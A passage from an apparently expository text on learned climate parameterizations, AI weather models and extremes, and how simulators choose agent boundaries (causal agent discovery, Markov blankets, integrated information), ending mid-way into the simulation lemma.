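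Modellers represent processes too small for the grid with a *parameterization*, which *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes as an approximation of their combined effect on the variables that the grid resolves. For example, the usual convection scheme in ICON, a German climate model, represents all the convective clouds in a column of air by one updraft and one downdraft. Modellers then adjust uncertain numbers in these schemes, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall, until the model's output resembles observations. According to *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), such hand-tuned schemes lead to systematic biases and large error bars on projected warming.

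A finer grid would help, but even a global model with points one kilometre apart only partly resolves convection, and it needs too much computing power to run for many decades under many emissions scenarios. A neural network might instead learn the effect of clouds from a short, fine-grid simulation and estimate that effect in a long one with much less computation.

### One time step with a network inside

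A hybrid climate model keeps the written equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network for some or all of the parameterization. ClimSim, a public dataset for training such networks, comes from a model that has a small cloud simulator inside every column of its grid. The low-resolution version has 384 columns for the whole globe, each with 60 levels. Each column contains a two-dimensional strip of 64 narrower columns, 2 kilometres apart. Every 20 simulated minutes, the host model passes the large column's averages to the cloud simulator, runs it over that interval and takes back its average effect. ClimSim stores the averages before and after, and a network learns to predict the second from the first without simulating clouds.

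Once the network has replaced the cloud simulator, a time step goes as follows:

1. The host model gives the network the column's temperature, humidity, cloud and wind at every level, along with surface values such as air pressure and incoming sunlight.
2. The network returns a rate of change for temperature, water vapour, cloud and wind at each level, plus the rain, the snow and the radiation that reaches the ground.
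3. The host model multiplies the rates by 1,200 seconds and adds the results to the column's state.
4. It then applies the remaining processes, including the winds that carry air between columns. The result is the network's input for the next step.

The original cloud simulator carried the arrangement of clouds inside the column from one step to the next, but the network never receives it. As with the room whose walls the builder left out, earlier steps therefore contain information that the current averages lack. A common remedy, which climate researchers call convective memory, is to add the rates of change from the last few steps to the inputs.

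### Testing a network alone and testing it coupled

Researchers can test the network alone (they call this "offline") by giving it stored states and comparing its outputs $\hat{y}$ with the outputs $y$ of the cloud simulator. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y$. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In a coupled ("online") test, the network runs inside the host model, so its outputs affect its later inputs. This is an example of a closed-loop test.

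A high $R^2$ does not guarantee a stable coupled run. Suppose the true temperature change in a step has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the network's only error is adding 0.001 degrees too much at every step. This lowers $R^2$ by just 0.0001. But a year has 26,280 steps of 20 minutes, so the error would grow to about 26 degrees if nothing else in the model counteracted it.

Errors can also carry the model into states that the training data don't contain. The network's predictions are less reliable there, so the errors can grow until the calculation breaks down. A stored test set gives little warning of this because its inputs come from a simulation that was working properly, and they stay correct even when the network's previous output was wrong.

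### From a competition to a running climate model

In 2024 the data-science platform Kaggle hosted a three-month competition on ClimSim with $50,000 in prizes. About 700 teams submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions. The ranking used $R^2$ on stored data, averaged over all the outputs, so teams could win without running a climate model. Hundreds of teams beat the strongest existing network, a U-Net, which compresses the column and then restores its detail.

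Lin and colleagues then tested whether the winners' ideas worked in a running model. They took one architecture from each of the top five teams, added the U-Net, and trained all six in five configurations with three random starting points each, for a total of 90 networks. When all six architectures used the same data preparation and training settings, the winners' lead over the U-Net on stored data nearly vanished. They then coupled each network to the host model for up to five simulated years.

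In the standard configuration, every architecture except ConvNeXt ran without drifting. Hybrid models with this much cloud physics had often crashed before, so Lin and colleagues regard stability across such different designs as a milestone. But scores on stored data were a poor guide to which changes would help in coupled runs. Adding convective memory, large-scale influences and latitude to the inputs raised those scores for all six architectures. In the coupled runs, the same change gave ConvNeXt the lowest temperature errors of any architecture in that configuration. The Squeezeformer, which came from the team that won the competition and had the best stored-data scores of the six, crashed within ten simulated days because of the change.

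A network's random starting point hardly affected $R^2$, but in one configuration it determined whether the network finished the run or crashed in its fourth year. Three starting points per design are therefore too few to tell which architecture is best.

The runs that did not crash made similar mistakes whatever the architecture. They had too little water vapour in the tropics and underestimated extreme rainfall, although the extra inputs partly corrected this. The networks had already shared errors when tested on stored data. They made the tropical air too moist near the surface and too dry higher up, and these errors grew with heavier rain. Since six such different designs err in the same direction, the cause probably lies in what they share, including the coarse inputs. Lin and colleagues suggest giving the networks information about how the clouds are arranged and adding a random component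 to their outputs. These are the memory and noise terms that appear in the Mori-Zwanzig formalism whenever a modeller drops variables.

These tests measured error against the original model with its cloud simulators. A low error therefore shows that the network is a good replacement for those simulators, but it gives little evidence of how well the hybrid model matches the real climate.

### Ten years with learned clouds

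Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, compared their hybrid model with observations. Its neural network handles cloud microphysics, the formation and growth of droplets, ice, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail). The network learned from 12 days of a global simulation with a 5-kilometre grid, averaged to an 80-kilometre grid, and then ran inside the ICON climate model on that grid. One part of the network identifies grid cells with no microphysical activity, 81 per cent of the total, and another predicts the rates of change in the rest.

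They varied the amount of training data and the size of the network, and recorded how long each coupled run stayed stable:

| Training samples | Network parameters | $R^2$ on stored data | Stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.6735 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,248 | 0.6937 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.7215 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,248 | 0.7328 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.7421 | at least 10 years |
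| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.6812 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.7133 | 2 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that the score alone is not a good measure of stability. Networks with higher scores mostly lasted longer, but a difference of 0.07 separates a run of five days from one of ten years, and no one could tell from the scores alone that 0.73 was too low.

Stability also depended on a few hard rules. The model crashed within days without a rule against negative amounts of water. Adding that rule let runs last several years, and a second rule, which kept rates of change within the range seen in training, extended them to the full ten years. These two rules typically changed the output at fewer than one grid point in a thousand at any step. A third rule, which conserved water exactly in every cell, kept the model stable but put clouds at the wrong heights. Sarauer and colleagues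 dropped it because the conventional scheme balances water over a whole column rather than in each cell.

The ten-year run did not drift, but its clouds were worse than those of the conventional scheme. Clouds covered 68.5 per cent of the globe, compared with 63.5 per cent in observations and 64.4 per cent with the conventional scheme. As a result, they reflected about 7 watts per square metre too much sunlight, whereas the conventional scheme was off by less than 1. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts per square metre. The map of cloud cover matched observations less well than a uniform map of the observed average would. Both schemes produced less than a third of the observed cloud ice, although satellite estimates of it are very uncertain. Average surface temperature was almost exactly right in both, but this is weak evidence for either scheme because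 the model took its sea surface temperatures from observations.

Some of the error may come from the short training period. After separate tuning, the two versions matched observed clouds and radiation equally well in January, but the learned version's error was more than twice as large in July. The training data came from the northern winter, and Sarauer and colleagues suspect that the network learned relationships specific to that season. They have not tested the network in a warmer climate, which a projection would require. It also currently makes ICON three times slower.

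### Using the conventional scheme where the network expects to be wrong

A network can also estimate its own error. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a convection network on ClimSim and moved it to ICON, a different climate model from the one that produced the data. The network has a second set of outputs that predict how large the error in the first set will be. During a run, the program ranks each predicted error against those on a stored validation set, which gives a percentile $q$, and calculates a weight $\lambda$. The weight is 1 up to a chosen percentile $p_0$ and 0 from a higher percentile $p_1$ upwards. Between the two it falls in a straight line:

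$$\lambda = \frac{p_1 - q}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

The model then uses $\lambda$ times the network's output plus $1-\lambda$ times the conventional scheme's output. With $p_0 = 10$ and $p_1 = 60$, it uses only the network's output up to the 10th percentile and only the conventional scheme's output above the 60th. At the 35th percentile, it weights the two equally.

In one-year runs, the error in average rainfall by latitude was 0.49 millimetres a day with the conventional scheme, 0.60 with a network alone and 0.39 with this mixture. The mixture also nearly removed the spurious second band of heavy rain south of the equator, a familiar fault of climate models. It relied more on the conventional scheme in moist, unstable tropical air, where convection is hardest to predict.

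Heuer and colleagues tried many settings and chose this one because it had the lowest rainfall error against the same observations, so the comparison favors it. On the other hand, ICON's other parameters had been tuned to suit the conventional scheme. The network in the mixture was also trained with a term that rewards conserving energy and water, while the network that ran alone wasn't, so the improvement isn't all due to mixing.

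If the predicted errors had been distributed in ICON as they were on the validation set, the network's average weight would have been 0.35. It was 0.67, so the network predicted smaller errors in ICON, which it was not trained on, than on data from the model it was trained on. Heuer and colleagues take this as a sign that ICON's states differ considerably from the training data. A low predicted error is least trustworthy when the inputs are unfamiliar, and they acknowledge that a separate detector for such inputs might be more reliable. In a later experiment, they added random noise to the inputs during training, and both the mixture and a network alone then ran stably for 20 years.

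### Weather models learned whole

Some weather models use no written equations. They learn to predict the next state of the global atmosphere from decades of past states, much as learned models of robot scenes learn from video. They usually train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. On average, the best learned models now forecast more accurately than the leading physics-based models, using a fraction of the computing power. However, these averages mostly reflect ordinary weather. The equations in a physics-based model also apply to storms stronger than any on record, though its parameterizations may not.

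In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a learned model, FourCastNet, on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. The two were about equally accurate on global weather, but the second could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Other versions, trained without strong cyclones in just one ocean basin, retained some skill there. The model could therefore apply what it had learned in one region to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of extreme weather.

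In a paper that first appeared in 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared several learned models with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models had larger errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and they underestimated how often records fell and by how much.

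These models don't always do worse on rare events. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a learned model, with ECMWF's for 104 typhoons. Pangu-Weather's position errors were on average 9.4 per cent larger than ECMWF's for the 14 typhoons that turned suddenly, but 13.5 per cent smaller for the 83 ordinary ones and 32.9 per cent smaller for the 7 that looped. Looping tracks were even rarer in this sample than sudden turns, so rarity alone can't explain the larger errors, though both groups are small. Xu and colleagues attribute those errors to the model's poor representation of a storm's inner structure, which matters most when the surrounding winds are too weak to steer the storm.

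All three studies used deterministic models, which issue a single forecast and are typically trained to minimize average squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach winds of 30 or 60 metres per second. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 45, which is too weak for the severe case even though the model has the odds right. A single run of a physics-based model instead gives one possible outcome, such as 30 or 60. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing these two kinds of forecast is unfair because they estimate different quantities. They compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. On extreme heat over land, learned ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's in every region and at every lead time tested, including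 on record-breaking events.

This weakens the case, at least for heat, that learned models fail on record-breaking events in general. It doesn't overturn the result of Sun and colleagues. Their two versions of FourCastNet differed only in their training data, so the way the model learned can't by itself explain the difference in results. The findings may well be compatible. A temperature that breaks the record in one place is often unremarkable in another, so the training data can include similar heat from elsewhere, while a storm stronger than any in the data has no such counterpart.

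Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Each forecast ran for 15 days with about 50 members. They converted the members' predicted storm positions into a probability map and scored it by the probability it gave to the storm's true position. Among the 2025 storms with enough data to score, the learned models FGN and GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90 per cent and 78 per cent respectively. In the earlier years, an older version of GenCast beat it on 68 per cent. The 2025 models' advantage was also larger near cyclones than over the whole globe, which is evidence against the idea that they succeed only on ordinary weather.

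The track scores leave out storms that too few ensemble members predicted, and the evaluation did not count false alarms. It also included every storm of roughly hurricane strength without separating out those stronger than any in the training data, so it leaves Sun and colleagues' question open.

Cyclone strength remains the models' weak point. In 2025 FGN and GenCast located the strongest winds more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble, but they underestimated peak speeds in short- and medium-range forecasts, while the ensemble's peak speeds stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Its grid is too coarse to capture the narrow ring around the eye where the wind is strongest, so the models were trained on storms that were too weak. Both models were trained further on the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution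 forecasts, which have stronger peak winds, but their own peak winds stayed close to those in ERA5.

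## Why are agents fixed in advance, and can a model find them instead?

Unlike a weather model, a simulator of people, robots or firms contains agents, which choose what to do. Its builder has to decide where each agent ends as well as how much detail to keep. The *agent boundary* assigns every variable either to an agent or to its surroundings. Builders usually set it before the first run and never change it, mainly because a fixed list of agents makes the simulator far smaller.

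### What a fixed list saves

Suppose ten people sit around a table in the hospital canteen, and each is in one of five states, such as eating, talking or looking at a phone. Together they have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, joint states. A full transition table holds a probability for each pair of current and next joint states, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ entries. Storing it would take about 760 terabytes, and no set of recordings could provide enough data to estimate every entry.

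The builder can instead give each person a separate table. If $s_i$ is the state of the person in seat $i$, and seat 10 is next to seat 1, then

$$T(s' \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{10} T_i\big(s_i' \mid s_{i-1},\, s_i,\, s_{i+1}\big).$$

Multiplying the ten probabilities assumes that, given everyone's present state, their next states are independent of one another. This assumption alone cuts the number of entries to about 488 million. The formula also assumes that a person's next state depends only on the present states of that person and their two neighbours. Each person's table then has 625 entries (125 combinations of present states times 5 next states), and the ten tables have 6,250 in total.

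Distant people can still affect one another, since influence travels around the table one seat per step. But the independence assumption fails when two neighbours start a conversation. Both begin talking in the same step, while the formula randomly picks each person's action separately and often leaves one of them talking to nobody. The assumption also fails when a fire alarm makes all ten people stand up at once.

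### How builders write the agents in

An agent-based model holds a record for each individual and a rule for each kind of individual. At every step, the program applies the rule to the values each individual can observe, then updates that individual's record. Individuals may enter or leave, but the kinds stay the same. For example, a group of households can't become a tenants' union unless the builder defined unions as one of the kinds.

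Defining a mathematical game starts with listing its players. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a version called a causal game, which consists of a set of agents $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and variables that are already labelled. An agent chooses the value of a *decision* variable and tries to maximize a *utility* variable. All other variables are *chance* variables. Each decision and utility variable belongs to a particular agent.

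In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each learner has its own actions and reward, and the dynamics $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ take one action from each learner. Training changes the learners' policies but not their number. Designers of systems in which several language models work together follow the same pattern. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, lists the "agent team" and the external environment as separate elements.

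### Moving the boundary changes the values

There are often several reasonable places to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from the screen. A preprocessing step shrinks the image to a lower resolution before it reaches the program's neural network. This step could count as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program plays the same way under both descriptions, but they generally give different optimal values $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards.

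A minimal example has two equally likely situations, $s_A$ and $s_B$, and a single available action, which earns 1 in $s_A$ and 0 in $s_B$. The learner can't tell the situations apart. If this limitation is part of the agent, the environment has two states, with optimal values of 1 and 0. If it is part of the environment, there is one state with a random reward and an optimal value of 0.5. The learner receives identical data in both cases, but a standard theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.5 under one description and at least −0.5 under the other. The second guarantee is uninformative because no reward is negative.

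The expected return of any fixed policy stays the same, since one can measure it by running the policy many times and averaging, but the best achievable return can change. In another of Jiang's examples, a game ends in one of two states. Action A earns 1 in the first state, action B earns 1 in the second, and the wrong action earns nothing. The player's earlier moves determine the probability $p$, at least 0.5, of ending in the first state. A player who can tell the two states apart always earns 1 and has no reason to raise $p$. A player who can't should always choose A, which earns $p$ on average, and should use the earlier moves to raise $p$. Demonstrations by the better-informed player can therefore be useless to the other. In the same way, an operator who reads pedestrians' faces could mislead a robot that learns from the operator's demonstrations but can't see those faces.

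At the extreme, the environment includes the random number generator. Every transition is then deterministic, and the optimal policy is that of a player who knows the result of each coin toss in advance. Simulator users can include the generator by accident if they save a state by copying the program's whole memory. The same action then has the same outcome every time they reload, and a planner that searches from such copies will find plans that depend on random outcomes it could not have predicted.

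Jiang points out that many learning algorithms behave the same wherever one draws the boundary between agent and environment. The boundary matters when someone makes a claim about optimal values, copies an expert, or reloads a saved state.

### Is agency itself a matter of choice?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point from values to agency. They adopt a common account of agents as having four defining properties, and argue that each depends on a prior choice. Together these choices make up a *frame*.

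An agent must be an *individual*, separate from its surroundings. But when a person feels their way with a stick, the boundary could be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. An agent must also be the *source of its actions*. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. Whether a system meets it depends on which causal variables the modeller includes.

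An agent must have a *goal*, but any behaviour fits some goal. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal. Lastly, an agent must *adapt*. A fixed policy looks like it adapts because it gives different outputs for different inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way, which doesn't look like adaptation. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work.

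Some ways of dividing a scene into agents predict better than others. Suppose a parent and child walk towards the robot hand in hand, and they are equally likely to pass on its left or its right. A simulator that treats them as two independent agents will send them around opposite sides half of the time. It gives each of the two real outcomes, both left or both right, a probability of 0.25, while a simulator that treats them as one unit gives each 0.5. After 20 such encounters, the observed outcomes are about a million times more probable under the single-unit model. A robot that plans with the two-agent model may also try to drive between them.

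Abel and colleagues allow for something like this when they mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. But they also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", and the example counts against that, because some frames can be better than others even if a measurement requires choosing one.

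Predictive accuracy rules out boundaries that cut through a strong dependence, but it doesn't settle how many agents there are. A simulator that models two people separately and adds a variable for their joined hands predicts just as well as one that treats them as a single unit. Past behaviour is also weak evidence of goals. The stuck thermostat and a working one set to 20 degrees behave alike until somebody turns the dial.

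### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it perfectly, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It decides to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its final position ($X$) matches its decision with probability $p = 0.75$ and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right succeeds with probability

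$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the figures swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if only $p$ changes, to 0.25.

The test gives each variable a partner, its *mechanism*, which describes how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, that of $U$ is the placement of the cheese, and that of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. Changing a mechanism means changing it for good, over many repeated trials, so that the mouse can learn about it. The procedure then goes as follows:

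1. Hold everything fixed except two variables or mechanisms, change one of them and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, so it receives an arrow from each.
2. Find out which arrows reflect something the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter makes finding cheese independent of position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which therefore mattered only as a means. The response to the cheese's placement has no further effect of that kind behind it. It stops only if the mouse's decision no longer affects its position. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow *terminal*.
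3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows link belong to the same agent. Here $D$ is a decision, $U$ is its utility, and the mouse is the only agent.

The first two steps form Algorithm 1, and the last is Algorithm 2. Algorithm 3 works in reverse, starting from a proposed list of agents and deriving the arrows that should appear in experiments, so a modeller can check the list.

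Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right agents under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can replace any mechanism with any other and let the agents learn about the change. An experimenter can't do this with the people in a hospital. It is much easier in software, but the builder of a hand-written simulator already knows where the agents are. The procedure would be more informative on a learned simulator, because its builder doesn't know this in advance.

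Many simulated people would fail this test. A pedestrian in a social-force model steps aside according to a formula. If a programmer reversed the effect of every step, the pedestrian would keep applying the same formula and walk into the robot. A thermostat also fails, since it would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Likewise, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent by this test, but the training process that produced it is.

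The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
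| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these is wrong. Someone did choose the blueprint, and by doing so also chose the thermometer.

Merging variables can change the number of agents in a model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" picks the action that the critic rates highest. By the test, this system has two agents, because the critic tries to estimate accurately and the actor tries to follow the critic's ratings. A coarser model that leaves out the critic has one agent, which tries to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. A third diagram, which includes the critic but treats the actor as a mechanism rather than an agent, is wrong because it implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward.

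### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for a boundary in the statistics, without any experiments. A *Markov blanket* around some internal variables $\mu$ is a set of variables $b$ that separates them from the external variables $\eta$:

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Anyone who knows $b$ learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. According to *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020), the blanket of a variable in a causal diagram consists of its parents (direct causes), its children (direct effects) and its children's other parents. If the cheese's location is also a variable, the blanket of the mouse's position consists of the mouse's decision (a parent), whether the mouse got the cheese (a child) and the cheese's location (the child's other parent). The cheese's location is included because, if we know that the mouse got the cheese, learning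 that the cheese was on the left tells us where the mouse is.

Researchers who apply the idea to organisms divide the blanket into *sensory* states, which affect the inside but aren't affected by it, and *active* states, which affect the outside but aren't affected by it. For the corridor robot, these would be roughly the camera image and the wheel commands.

If a robot has memory, its present image and wheel commands may not be enough to separate inside from outside. Suppose a nurse walks behind a trolley and the robot remembers her. The present image and commands contain no trace of her, but the robot's internal belief still carries information about where she is. The full history of images and commands does separate inside from outside, because the missing information lies in the past, as it did with the omitted walls of the room.

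Many boundaries also move. People join a queue at one end and leave at the other, so a list of its members is soon out of date even though the queue persists. Beck and Ramstead, in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), address this by letting the label of each small component change over time, so that an object can keep its identity while its parts come and go. Their method finds objects, which are not necessarily agents. A queue, for example, has a boundary but makes no decisions. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses Markov blankets in a theory of agency, also does not treat every system with one as an agent.

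Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri criticized the wider use of Markov blankets in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish "Pearl blankets", a tool for reasoning about a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which supposedly mark the real edges of things. The names refer to Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept in 1988, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston. They object that people establish a blanket in a model and then draw conclusions about the world. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that this is a danger. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies to Bruineberg and colleagues that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and one changing over time. It adds that one can use Friston's theory purely as a modelling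 tool.

The builder of a simulator can accept the criticism and still use blankets, since the builder only needs a boundary that simplifies the model. But the blanket depends on which variables the model includes. If the builder adds a radio link between the robot and the hospital's lift, a blanket of only the camera and the wheels no longer separates the robot from its surroundings.

### Causal borders

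Larissa Albantakis and her collaborators look for boundaries in the pattern of cause and effect, using integrated information ($\Phi$), a quantity from a contested theory of consciousness. A set of elements has $\Phi > 0$ if all its parts constrain one another, so that any division of the set into parts loses some of those constraints. A set has a *causal border* if its $\Phi$ is at a local maximum.

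In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Albantakis compares two simulated creatures with small artificial brains. One brain contains a core whose elements all influence one another, and the causal border runs around that core, excluding the rest of the brain. The other has no such core and is "just a set of elements performing a function". A builder who lists each creature as one agent would miss this difference. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017) also finds causal borders when it applies the same analysis to a model of how yeast cells divide.

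A border can appear at more than one level of detail. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) describes a creature with a core of three coarse elements made up of 43 fine ones. The core has a border at both levels, and is more autonomous at the coarse level by this measure. Every larger set has a $\Phi$ of zero because the sensors and the remaining elements connect to the core in only one direction. This shortcut avoids a full search, which would have to consider about 8.8 trillion subsets of the 43 elements as well as the larger sets, and would be infeasible for a simulated city.

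A related method estimates how much of an action's cause lies inside the agent. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) describes creatures with at most eight on-off elements, evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. The method traces the causes of each movement back through the creature's brain for up to 15 steps. On the same task, creatures with one sensor relied more on internal elements than those with two, presumably because they had to remember what they could not see. Only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations reached 80 per cent success, and the main comparison uses those 11.

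Juel and colleagues concede that they chose in advance which sets of elements to treat as agents. They suggest a stricter definition, under which an agent must maintain its own causal border and be able to perform actions that originate inside it. Existing tools can check both parts of this definition, but only for very small systems.

### When the real boundary moves

An agent's boundary can shift even if no part of the system appears or disappears. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) models an agent and its environment as two interacting groups of elements. Depending on the strength of the connections within and between the groups, the most integrated unit is either the agent alone or the agent and environment together. A simulator with a fixed list of agents cannot represent such a change.

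Suppose two firms sell the same product. It costs nothing to make, and its price is 100 minus the firms' total output. If each firm chooses the output that maximizes its own profit given the other's output, each produces 33.3 and the price is 33.3. If the firms then merge, the merged firm maximizes its profit by producing 50, which raises the price to 50. A simulator that still has two independent firms will keep predicting a price of 33.3, however well it matched the data before the merger.

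A builder who foresees the merger can make the boundary between the firms adjustable by having each firm maximize its own profit plus $\lambda$ times the other's. Total output is then $200/(3+\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the separate firms, $\lambda = 1$ gives the merged one, and values in between describe firms that partly cooperate. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues would treat the merged firms as one agent, because it assigns decisions with a common utility to one agent. But the same rule also counts a human and a robot assistant as one agent when they share a goal, although they make separate decisions and only the human knows exactly what the goal is. Kenton and colleagues list this as an error that they hope to correct.

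People who act as a bloc cause a different problem. A simulator that treats them as independent can forecast results correctly and still be wrong about what would change them. Imagine a committee of nine that decides by majority, in which each member is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. The proposal passes half of the time, whether all nine vote independently or five of them always vote together. Now suppose a campaigner is considering persuading one of the other four. In the independent model, that member's vote decides the result whenever the remaining eight split evenly, which happens in 70 of 256 cases, or about 27 per cent. But if the five always vote together, they always have a majority, so persuading that member has no effect on the result.

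Software agents can act as a bloc without agreeing to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that many instances of one design can run in the same system, and that the system's behaviour can't be fully predicted from any single agent's design. Suppose ten agents each make a mistake on 10 per cent of tasks. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least six are wrong on the same task is about 1 in 6,800. If all ten run on one model and fail on exactly the same tasks, the chance is 1 in 10. The agents average one mistake per task in both cases, so a simulator that matches this average can still be wrong about how often a majority vote among them will fail.

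It isn't obvious whether such a system has ten agents, one for each instance, or a single agent, the underlying model. *Agentic Discovery* (2025) notes that a group of cooperating agents can appear to a client as a single agent. For the simulator, the shared cause matters more than the number of agents, and adding a variable for that cause is often enough. In the canteen, a variable for whether the fire alarm is ringing doubles the tables to 12,500 entries and adds only four more for its own transitions, if these depend on nothing else.

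But the builder has to know that something is missing. One sign is that the simulator's errors for different agents rise and fall together even after it accounts for the agents' present states. With ten agents, the builder has only 45 pairs to check. The check won't reveal a merger or a bloc before it forms, because the data contain no trace of it yet.

### Boundaries at several levels

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, want to build boundaries into world models. In an online dialogue, the researcher davidad says his main aim is to state formal rules against harming people or overriding their autonomy. To apply such rules, an AI system has to identify where a person begins and ends. He also expects boundaries to help with modelling at several levels at once, for example by describing a fluid as cells with a net flow across their boundaries.

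In a fluid simulation, the amount of fluid in a cell changes by exactly what flows in minus what flows out, whatever the cell's size. Two neighbouring cells can therefore be merged into a larger one, and the flow between them cancels out. One could try to nest people inside households and households inside nations in the same way. But the flow across a boundary can depend on detail inside the cell, such as clouds in a climate model, so a well-defined boundary doesn't guarantee that the coarse description contains enough information to predict how it will change.

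Davidad also suggests making boundaries part of the basic vocabulary an AI system uses to describe the world, so that the system is more likely to represent people as distinct entities. In his main plan, though, humans help choose the entities in the model. Boundaries might then be only a way of interpreting a model written in neutral causal terms.

Davidad relies on a formal definition, which he credits to Andrew Critch, with one global clock that advances in discrete steps. He calls this inadequate and would prefer to record only which events causally precede which others. A shared clock is awkward for a model with several levels, because a person may react within a second while a government takes months. Scott Garrabrant wants to remove time from the definition altogether, which davidad expects to be harder still.

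An AI system should also allow some boundary crossings. A patient who agrees to have a tumour removed wants the surgeon to cut through the skin, and a system that protected the patient's boundary without exception would stop the operation. Critch's proposed "boundary protocols" would let people consent to such crossings. Davidad thinks this approach would be better than his own if it worked, but he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematical details.

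## Why does a small error in prediction become a large error in action?

A simulator with well-chosen variables and agents can still get its probabilities slightly wrong. Even if it errs in only one step out of a hundred, a plan may run for hundreds of steps and is then likely to include an error. Each step starts where the last one ended, so an error can carry into the steps after it. A planner also chooses the plans that score best in the simulator, and some of them score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.

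### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far errors in single steps can distort the value of a policy. It compares a real system with a model that has the same states, actions and discount $\gamma$ but somewhat different dynamics and rewards. The same policy $\pi$ runs in both. Let $P^\pi_s$ be the real distribution of next states from state $s$, and $R^\pi_s$ the real expected reward there, between 0 and 1. A hat marks the model's versions. Two numbers limit the error of a single step, for every state and policy:

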